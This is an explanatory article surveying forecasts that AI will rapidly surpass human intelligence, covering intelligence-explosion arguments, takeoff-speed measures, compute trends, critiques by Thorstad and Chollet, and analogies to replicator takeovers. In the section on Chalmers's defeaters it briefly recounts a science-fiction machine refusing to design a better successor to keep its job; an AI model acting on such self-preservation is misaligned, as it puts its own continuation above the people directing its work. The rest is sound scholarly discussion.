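# Forecasts that artificial minds will rapidly surpass human cognitive capacity

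## What do these forecasts claim?

Since the 1960s, some researchers have forecast that machines will match people at intellectual work, such as proving theorems, translating text or writing software, and then far surpass them within a short time. In the best-known version, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The idea has since become part of the plans of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having one system do more of the work of designing its successor.

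Forecasts of this kind usually bundle four claims:

1. Machines will reach the human level across cognitive work.
2. They will go well past it.
3. They will do so within months or a few years of reaching it.
4. The cause will be AI improving AI.

People can accept some of these claims and doubt the rest, and many do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that machine intelligence would plateau near human level, at least once many systems work together. They also say that nobody can yet reliably forecast how fast it would advance beyond that point. They describe four ways it could advance: bigger training runs, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that does AI research. Only the last depends on AI improving AI, so machines could in principle surpass people without it.

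People can also disagree about speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, which language models largely drafted and staff checked. It describes a position on which AI eventually takes over all of AI research, but a decade or more still passes before it far exceeds people, because ideas get harder to find or hardware and data run short. Evidence for one claim therefore does not carry over to related claims. A chart of machines catching up with people on exams is relevant to whether they will reach the human level, but much less relevant to what happens afterwards.

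### How people build and measure AI systems

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The program processes a very large number of examples, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the outputs. A language model, the type of system used in today's chatbots, starts by learning to predict the next piece of a text.

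To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the 2020 MMLU test covered expert knowledge in 57 subjects, and the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them well. Scores can also mislead when test questions have leaked into the training examples.

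AI developers use computing power, which the field calls compute, in three ways. They use training compute to produce a model, experimental compute to try out new methods before committing to a full training run, and inference compute to run finished models, whether for customers or for their own research. A shortage of any one of these could slow progress even if the others were plentiful.

Better algorithms can substitute for more hardware. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance doubles algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms.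 They round the product, a little over 11, down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", and warn that each factor is uncertain.

### The human level, and superintelligence

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on which person and which work, and Sarma and colleagues list several. One that is common in expert surveys requires machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A stricter one, from people who build forecasting models, requires machines to match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard.

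Superintelligence usually means a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive work. A program that only plays Go or only predicts protein shapes does not qualify, however good it is. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system well ahead of every individual scientist in every subject would meet the usual definition but might not meet theirs.

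These choices change the forecast because they set the start and end points of the period being forecast. Going from the median person to the best expert takes less time than going from the median person to an entire research field. Current models already surpass people at many tasks and lag at others, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, the first system to count as human-level overall will be superhuman at much of its work from the start.

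### When, and how fast

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is a separate question from its date. Suppose two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2060, but one expects human-level AI in 2030 and the other expects it in 2059. The first predicts an early, slow takeoff, with thirty years to watch and adjust. The second predicts a late, fast one, perhaps because she thinks today's methods lack some essential idea, and that once somebody finds it, AI will advance very quickly on the hardware of 2059.

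*Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people who worry little about catastrophe from AI now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the world only slowly. Date and speed may still be linked, though writers disagree about whether an earlier date makes a slow takeoff more or less likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument that it makes one more likely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts a slower takeoff if AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2045 than if this happens sooner.

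"Fast" has no agreed meaning, and Sarma and colleagues compare two ways of measuring it. In his 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. On his scale, a forecast of "months or a few years" describes a moderate takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would be extraordinary growth by historical standards. The two measures can give different results if large gains in capability stay inside the laboratories that make them.

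Tom Davidson proposed a third measure in 2023, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. It starts earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks by economic value, and ends at AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he predicted this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. The review compares this progress to the face of Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away.

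### Three curves

Much of the disagreement about speed concerns the shape of the growth curve. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, on a scale where 2 means it does twice as much research in a day. Its ability could rise by 1 unit a year, or it could double every 12 months. The doublings could also speed up, so that the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on.

| Months from start | Constant yearly gain | Doubling every 12 months | Doublings in 12, 6, 3, … months |
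|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 23.25 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 120 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

After a year the curves are at the same level, so an observer who had only the starting and one-year values could not tell them apart. The accelerating curve then pulls ahead. Its doubling times in months are 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, and because each term is half of what remains to 24, the total never exceeds 24. The tenth doubling brings the curve to 1,024 about 17 hours before the 24 months end. Steady doubling takes ten years to reach that level, and constant gains take 1,023 years.

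Ord writes all three shapes as one equation, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the current level raised to some power. A power of 0 gives the constant gain, and a power of 1 gives exponential growth, a fixed percentage per period. Any power above 1 gives singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The table's last column follows a power of 2. He takes a slower version of the same example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose 1985 model had doublings that took two years, one year, half a year and so on, reaching infinity after four years. The reasoning was that if AI researchers run on the chips they improve, doubling the chips' speed halves the time to the next doubling.

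Forecasters can use such a curve without expecting a real system to reach infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field does expect it, since some limit would take over first. Proponents claim that the accelerating curve could fit better than an exponential over a long stretch of capability before it breaks down. In growth models, whether AI research has the feedback that would produce such a curve depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

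A takeoff can be rapid even under plain exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. The time a machine spends in the human range then depends on the width of that range and the doubling time. If the best specialists do eight times as much as a typical one, which is three doublings, a system whose output doubles every 12 months crosses the gap in three years, and one whose output doubles every four months crosses it in a year. Davidson guessed in 2023 that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow by that much in four years, with no help from AI researchers beyond what the trend already includes.

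That calculation rests on one guess and one rough average, and capability may not keep pace with compute. Genewein and colleagues allow that each fixed step in ability might require ten times the compute of the last, in which case capability would rise only at a constant rate even as compute grew exponentially. So a forecaster who relies on an exponential has to say what is growing exponentially. But even if an explosion is unlikely, AI could still pass through the human range quickly.

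### Singularities and explosions

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a curve shoots to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1983 magazine piece, where he likened the arrival of minds greater than ours to the centre of a black hole, and a widely read 1993 essay spread it further. Today the term often means any very rapid takeoff, even exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" and also described the change as part of "one crazy exponential".

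The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies just as much. In its plainest sense, it means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ord uses the term whether machines do a small part of that work or all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon taper off. Cunningham and colleagues observe that others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In its loosest sense, the term could apply to almost any technology, since people have long used tools to make better tools.

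Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by defining four narrower things:

- A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. AI has had such loops for a long time.
- *R&D automatability* is the point at which AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. Firms might go on employing people even then, because of regulation or slow adoption.
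- *Self-sustaining acceleration* occurs when AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
- An *intelligence explosion* occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

None of these guarantees the next. If good ideas run out quickly enough, a fully automated laboratory could make slower progress every year. Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any date, as in Ord's example of doubly exponential growth, which overtakes every ordinary exponential.

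Other authors set a lower threshold for an explosion. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They defined an explosion to the interviewees as a process in which AI develops more advanced AI, each time faster and better, so that capabilities grow exponentially and, past some point, no human intervention is needed. If a laboratory run entirely by machines doubled its systems' ability every 12 months on a fixed stock of hardware, it would come close to meeting this definition, because its growth would be exponential and need no people. Cunningham and colleagues would not count it as an explosion, or even as a self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate would never rise.

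The researchers in those interviews used "takeoff", "singularity", "recursive improvement" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way, and all but two were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research. They differed widely over when it would happen and how quickly.

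## Why might machines pass the human level rather than stop there?

The classic argument that machines would not stop at the human level takes up one paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. With the missing steps written in, his argument runs:

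1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is better at it than people are.
3. People designed the machine, so a better designer than people can design a better machine.
4. Each new machine can do the same in turn, and the gains stay large enough, and come quickly enough, to add up.
5. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

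Good's conclusion depends on step 4, which he did not argue for. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better ones, but the first three steps set no minimum size for the improvement and no limit on the time it takes. If the second machine were one percent better than the first and took thirty years to design, those steps would all be true and there would be no intelligence explosion.

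The argument also assumes a first machine already far above every human being, so it cannot explain how machines surpass people in the first place. Good addressed this in an aside about B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini quotes in an online collection, he had assumed a less capable first machine, with the explosion beginning once a machine is "good enough" to take over the design of a better one.

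### Advantages that need no feedback

Speed is the simplest advantage that does not depend on AI improving AI. Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times faster than the brain does, but he added that the brain does far more things at once, so the machine would probably have to work in parallel too. A program that does the work of one good engineer at a human pace would do ten years of work in one year on hardware ten times as fast, without anyone learning anything new about intelligence.

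A second advantage is that machines can be copied. Each human engineer takes two decades or more to raise and train. A trained neural network is a set of numbers, so anyone with those numbers and enough hardware can immediately run another copy with all the same skills. Running a thousand copies takes a thousand times the inference compute, but the network only has to be trained once.

A trained model is stored as numbers, so developers can copy what it learns. If further training teaches one copy to read X-rays, they can load the new numbers into every other copy. Human radiologists have to pass on what they know by talking and writing, and each student starts from the beginning. Merging what many copies have learned separately is harder, because one set of changes can interfere with another, but developers can also train a single model on the records of what all the copies did.

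Memory matters too, though I. J. Good thought storage was the easy part. He estimated that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that the computers of his day could already hold that many. He was impressed by people's ability to recall the relevant statement from among those millions.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes extra speed from extra intelligence. A thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician, running at ten times human speed, would check an enormous number of proofs but might never find the one that a great mathematician finds in a year. Speed and copying therefore make it likely that a human-level system would soon outproduce people, but they leave open whether it could solve problems that no group of people could.

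Steps that cannot be sped up also limit the gains from faster machines. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the last tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. A laboratory that spends one day in ten waiting for a factory can speed up by no more than ten times, however fast its machines do the rest of the work. Such delays limit the pace of machine research, but the limit in this example is still ten times the human pace.

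### How wide is the human range?

Good's remark about double the cost implies that the range of human intelligence is narrow. If that were true, a developer who could build a machine as clever as an ordinary person would only need to double the budget to surpass the cleverest. People who expect a sudden takeoff often picture human abilities as a thin band on a scale that extends far below and far above it.

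Board games can be used to test how wide the range of human ability is, because people and programs play by the same rules. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's chess program Mac Hack played in human tournaments at amateur level in 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Chess programs therefore took thirty years to get from amateur to champion level, which they would have done almost at once if the human range were narrow.

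Computers took even longer to beat the best humans at Go. Researchers began writing Go programs in the 1960s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. But MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) recounts that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none, played only against itself, and was far above the human level after three days.

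Researchers took decades to find a method that worked, but the finished method took three days to go from random moves to playing better than the champions. Someone who thinks we already have the methods for general intelligence can therefore expect machines to cross the human range quickly, while someone who thinks each stage needs a new idea should expect slower progress, as in chess.

The width of the human range can also be measured in computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in compute had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. As an illustration, if each doubling of compute added 60 rating points, and 1,300 points separated a club amateur from a world champion, the range would be about 22 doublings wide. The single doubling that Good had in mind would add 60 points, enough for a program to score about 59 percent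 against its old version. If compute doubled every 18 months, crossing the range would take 33 years. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI today, it would take between six and seven years.

The record of game-playing programs is evidence against the idea that human ability spans only a narrow range, and equally clear evidence against the idea that progress stops at the human level. Chess programs kept improving after 1997, and no grandmaster can now expect to win a match against a good one. Progress did not become especially difficult at the top of the human range. But games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise them millions of times at little cost, so progress may be slower in medicine or politics.

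### From the human level to far beyond it

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that critics could see which part they were rejecting. He uses three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
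3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters". The time limits are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers suggests that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps, but his argument does not depend on this, so someone who expects a takeoff lasting forty years could accept all three premises.

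He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and in time people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster.

The second premise bears most directly on whether machines would stop at the human level. Chalmers bases it on the idea of an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron might not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the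 learning algorithm or extend the training. Nearly all of today's leading systems come from machine learning.

A critic who rejects this premise must hold that human intelligence is at or near the upper limit, or that the human ability to build minds happens to stop exactly at the human level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible. He says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit.

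The third premise repeats Good's step 4. It depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the process. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in one of Chalmers's own examples, no generation is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than that first system.

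Chalmers's evidence that the gains would continue is weak. He says that small differences in design ability among people seem to make large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained to be made, and cannot show that returns stay high for many generations. He adds that the example substitutes design ability for intelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they do not show that it is false.

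Chalmers's defeaters keep intelligent systems from using an ability they have. He lists disasters (such as a nuclear war that ends the research), disinclination, and active prevention (such as a government ban), and elsewhere adds shortages of resources such as energy. He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation to continue, or a motivation to stop. Good had already discussed an example of disinclination from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment.

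### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula, which Thorstad reproduces:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the system does its own design work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimisation power, the shape of the growth curve depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If it stays the same, growth is exponential, and if it halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

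Bostrom illustrated the last case with a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. He supported it with the history of hardware. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while human effort stays constant, the same effort produces a larger absolute gain each year, so recalcitrance must be falling.

Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. He cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that transistor counts kept doubling only because firms put in more money and people. If they are right, recalcitrance was rising. Doubling the transistors on a chip also does not make a computer twice as intelligent.

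Bostrom gave other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could simplify the first working brain emulation, train a system on a whole library instead of a small database, or add hardware. Thorstad accepts all three as plausible but says none would sustain an explosion for long. He is probably right, but passing the human level does not require a long explosion, and a few large but ordinary improvements like these might be enough. Bostrom's two remaining suggestions were that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, and that a system might suddenly become able to reason about its own design. As Thorstad says, Bostrom gave no evidence for either.

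### Do discoveries get harder too quickly?

Thorstad's wider case against an explosion starts with the burden of proof. The view he attacks requires growth to keep accelerating until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He argues that this claim is extraordinary, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence, not just a demonstration that it could happen.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the careless fish near the surface go first and later catches take hours or days. New drug approvals in the United States fell from over forty per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would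 face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Physical limits add to the difficulty, since the best chips already use transistors only about ten times the width of an atom.

Progress need not slow when research productivity falls, because more research effort can make up for it, as happened in the chip industry. When machines do the research, they can provide the additional effort themselves.

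Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites the linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and invites his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential growth.

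The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. On the scale chess players use, a lead of 400 rating points predicts that the stronger player will score ten times as many points as the weaker one, and a lead of 800 predicts a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio, so the same games can count as linear or exponential progress depending on which measure is used. Chalmers admits that his own argument also depends on the choice of measure. For any measure of intelligence on which it succeeds, he says, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. We therefore can't tell from chess ratings how much a gain in ability would help in a laboratory.

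François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a similar objection years earlier. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) argued that science advances at a roughly constant rate, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because growing difficulty offsets the growing effort. If anything, he thought, physics improved slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

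Chollet backed this with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers took turns, each with 100 points of effort, and chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they could complete. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline, but the impact fell by 61 percent and then by 21 percent, whereas an exponential decline falls by the same percentage at each step.

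He then assumed that when an AI researches AI, the value of successive discoveries declines exponentially. If each discovery is worth half as much as the one before, their total value never exceeds twice that of the first. The system gets faster for a while, and then its progress fades towards zero. Chollet allowed that growth might look exponential early on if there were enough big discoveries to make. His model has a ceiling only because he assumed that discoveries lose value in this way, and it doesn't specify whether that ceiling is below the human level or far above it.

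In 2012 he judged that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while algorithms had become only a few times better. His view of algorithms has held up poorly, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. But the people who achieved this had growing budgets, so his claim that progress depends on ever more effort could still be true.

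Neither Thorstad nor Chollet gives much reason to expect a halt at the human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. He also says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. He and Chollet instead attack step 4 of Good's argument and the third premise of Chalmers's.

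### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet returned to the subject in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, arguing that intelligence is always part of a larger system, so nobody can improve a mind without limit while its situation stays the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the institute's reply, which quotes the essay.

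Chollet denied that there is any such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random selection from all possible problems, because it contains patterns. Imagine three ways to predict a coin that may be biased:

- One program always gives heads a 73 percent chance, and does well only with a coin that has exactly that bias.
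- A second estimates the bias from the tosses so far, and soon does well with any biased coin.
- A person can also notice that heads comes up on every third toss, a pattern the second program would never find.

Each is more general than the one before in any world that contains such patterns, and something more general than a person may exist.

Chollet also argued that every known intelligence is specialised. He said that a human brain is specialised for being human, and might not survive a few days in the body of an octopus on the sea floor. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, which their ancestors never did and an octopus could not do.

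According to Chollet, feral children, who grow up without human company, never acquire language or other human behaviour. He took this as evidence that much of human intelligence lies in the surrounding culture. Yudkowsky thought it showed only that a species comes to rely on whatever its surroundings always supply, as the visual parts of the brain rely on light to develop. A designer, he argued, might still be able to build a mind that needed less. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players without the masters and centuries of recorded games they learn from.

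Go is unusually easy to learn from, though, because the program can play out any position exactly and learn who won at once. To find out whether a drug works, someone has to give it to patients and wait. In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, Chollet made a version of his argument that fits such cases better. He accepted that systems can improve themselves, but said that improving one part soon makes another part the bottleneck. This version of his objection is again about step 4. A system that had to wait for experiments could still be better than any human scientist at planning them and interpreting the results.

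### What if intelligence is not one quantity?

The discussion so far assumes that minds can be compared on one scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence, rejects it, and notes that forecasts of an explosion sometimes rely on it. On its alternative view, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and a brilliant IQ test score does not justify assuming broad ability. If so, there may be no moment at which AI as a whole reaches or passes the human level, and "AI+" in Chalmers's premises has no clear meaning.

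Chalmers saw the difficulty and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires an ability, such as programming, where a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more again. It also requires a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Large enough gains in programming need only bring some gain in the other ability, either in the same system or in the ones it builds.

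In this form, the argument needs separate evidence for each ability. Better programmers could plausibly build better scientific software, and Chalmers thinks science is more likely to benefit than happiness. He is also less sure about wisdom than about calculation. Machines might therefore far surpass people in some kinds of work and stay behind them for a long time in others.

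## What do past transitions between replicators show?

Some writers expect machines to surpass people, and they base this on the history of life rather than on how minds work. Human culture grew out of biological evolution and then changed much faster than genes could. Digital information has grown out of human culture and can change faster still, so these writers think it may overtake culture in the same way.

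The argument uses the idea of a replicator. Information is a replicator if cells, people or machines copy it, the copies vary, and some versions lead to more copies than others. Those versions become common without anyone planning it. Genes are the standard example.

Songs can meet these conditions too. In the "Memes" chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins (1976) describes the saddleback, a bird that lives on islands off New Zealand. Young males learn their songs from neighbouring males and do not inherit them from their fathers. The island that the biologist P. F. Jenkins studied had about nine songs. Occasionally a bird miscopied a song, and in several cases younger birds then copied the new version accurately.

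### From genes to culture

Dawkins thought human culture evolves in a similar way, on a far larger scale. He coined the word "meme" for anything people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. Memes compete for people's attention, because a brain can do only one or a few things at once. They can also change quickly. English has changed so much in the twenty or so generations since Geoffrey Chaucer that he could not hold a conversation with today's speakers.

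Dawkins wrote that DNA was the only replicator worth talking about for more than three billion years. But he argued that whenever conditions allow a new replicator to appear, it will "tend to take over" and start its own kind of evolution, which need not benefit the old replicator. For example, a vow of celibacy can spread through a religious order for centuries even though the people who keep it have no children.

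Waring and Wood, who study human evolution, argue that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture because culture lets people adapt faster. Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution* quotes a statement in which Wood called the contest between culture and genes "not even close". If they are right, culture has overtaken genes as the main way people adapt, but people still need genes to grow brains.

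### Genetic takeover

The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed a more drastic kind of change in 1982, in which one hereditary material replaces another entirely. He called it a genetic takeover, and thought it explained how life began:

1. Clay crystals grew in water, and new layers repeated irregularities in the layers before them.
2. Some patterns helped crystals to grow and spread, so those patterns became more common.
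3. Some crystals helped to form organic molecules, which in turn helped the crystals to survive.
4. Some of those molecules began to replicate, so that one organism had two hereditary materials.
5. The organic material did more and more of the work, until the organism no longer needed the clay.

The clay theory has not won wide acceptance, as Darling notes in *Cairns-Smith, Alexander Graham (1931–2016)*. Frozen Evolution's *Clay hypothesis of the origin of life* objects that it is hard to imagine how information could pass from flaws in a crystal to the sequence of a nucleic acid such as DNA. But the theory may not need this transfer, since the nucleic acid could build up its own information while the crystals were still working.

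The web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith* quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who found very little experimental evidence for clay life but considered the principle of takeover sound. Many biologists think life used RNA as its hereditary material before DNA. If so, that takeover was between two closely related molecules, so it is weak evidence about takeovers between replicators as different as brains and computers.

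In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines. People already depend on culture, a large and growing body of information stored outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people, but machines do more each year to maintain and expand it. Moravec expected that machines would eventually be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. The takeover would then be complete, and culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next. He thought the process had already started, and titled a 1989 chapter *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*.

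In this comparison, people correspond to the clay. A complete takeover would require machines that can reproduce without human help, which means they would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories. A system could far surpass every human scientist and still depend on people for electricity. Superintelligence could therefore arrive well before a takeover in Moravec's sense, or without one.

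### Blackmore's third replicator

In *Temes*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) counts genes as the first replicator, memes as the second and digital information as a possible third. She called the third kind "temes", short for technological memes, and now calls them "tremes". For information to count as a new replicator, machines must copy, vary and select it. Storing it outside the brain is not enough, since printed books already do that.

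Blackmore thought this was beginning to happen in 2010, though people still did most of the varying and selecting. One of her examples was the search engine, which selects pages by its own rules and presents them in new combinations. *Memes and the Singularity*, a Skepticblog post about her theory, objected that people still complete the cycle, because they give the information context and use it. It also doubted that anyone could say exactly when machines had made the transition. Today's AI systems produce far more new material than a search engine does, but companies still decide which models to train, sell and delete.

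The three kinds of information differ in ways that affect how fast each can change:

| | Genes | Culture | Digital information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | DNA in cells | Brains, speech and writing | Electronic memory and disks |
| Copying fidelity | Very high; in people, roughly one error per 100 million letters per generation | Low for an idea people retell, high for a printed text | Almost perfect, because machines detect and correct errors |
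| Time per generation | About 20 minutes in fast-growing bacteria, 25 to 30 years in people | Minutes for a rumour, years for a skilled trade | Seconds to copy a file, weeks or months to train a large AI model |
| Dependence on the earlier replicator | None today, though another material may have come before DNA | Needs brains, which cannot develop without genes | Needs people to build and power computers, and to make most choices about what to copy |

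Accurate copying helps preserve an improvement but does not create one. A program that people copy a million times without error has not evolved. Copying speed can also be a misleading guide to how fast AI improves, because developing a better AI model takes months of research and training, and growth models of AI progress depend on that longer interval.

### The argument from analogy

Dawkins, Moravec and Blackmore each supply part of the following argument, though none of them sets it out in this form:

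1. Genes gave rise to brains that could carry culture.
2. Culture then changed far faster than genes, and the species that had it came to dominate the planet.
3. Culture has given rise to digital information, which machines copy faster and more accurately than people copy culture.
4. When a new replicator is faster than the one that produced it, it usually overtakes it.
5. So digital information will probably overtake human culture, and machines will surpass people.

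The events in the first three steps are fairly uncontroversial, whatever one thinks of the word "replicator". Step 4 generalises to all replicators, mainly from the single case in steps 1 and 2. The conclusion adds a claim about intelligence that is not in any of the earlier steps.

### Do new replicators usually take over?

The usual list of replicators leaves out those that never became important. Saddleback songs qualify as replicators and can change within one bird's lifetime, far faster than its genes, but they have not transformed the species or its islands. Whales and dolphins also imitate one another. Any estimate of how often a new replicator takes over has to count such cases, including the bird and monkey culture that Dawkins dismisses as "interesting oddities".

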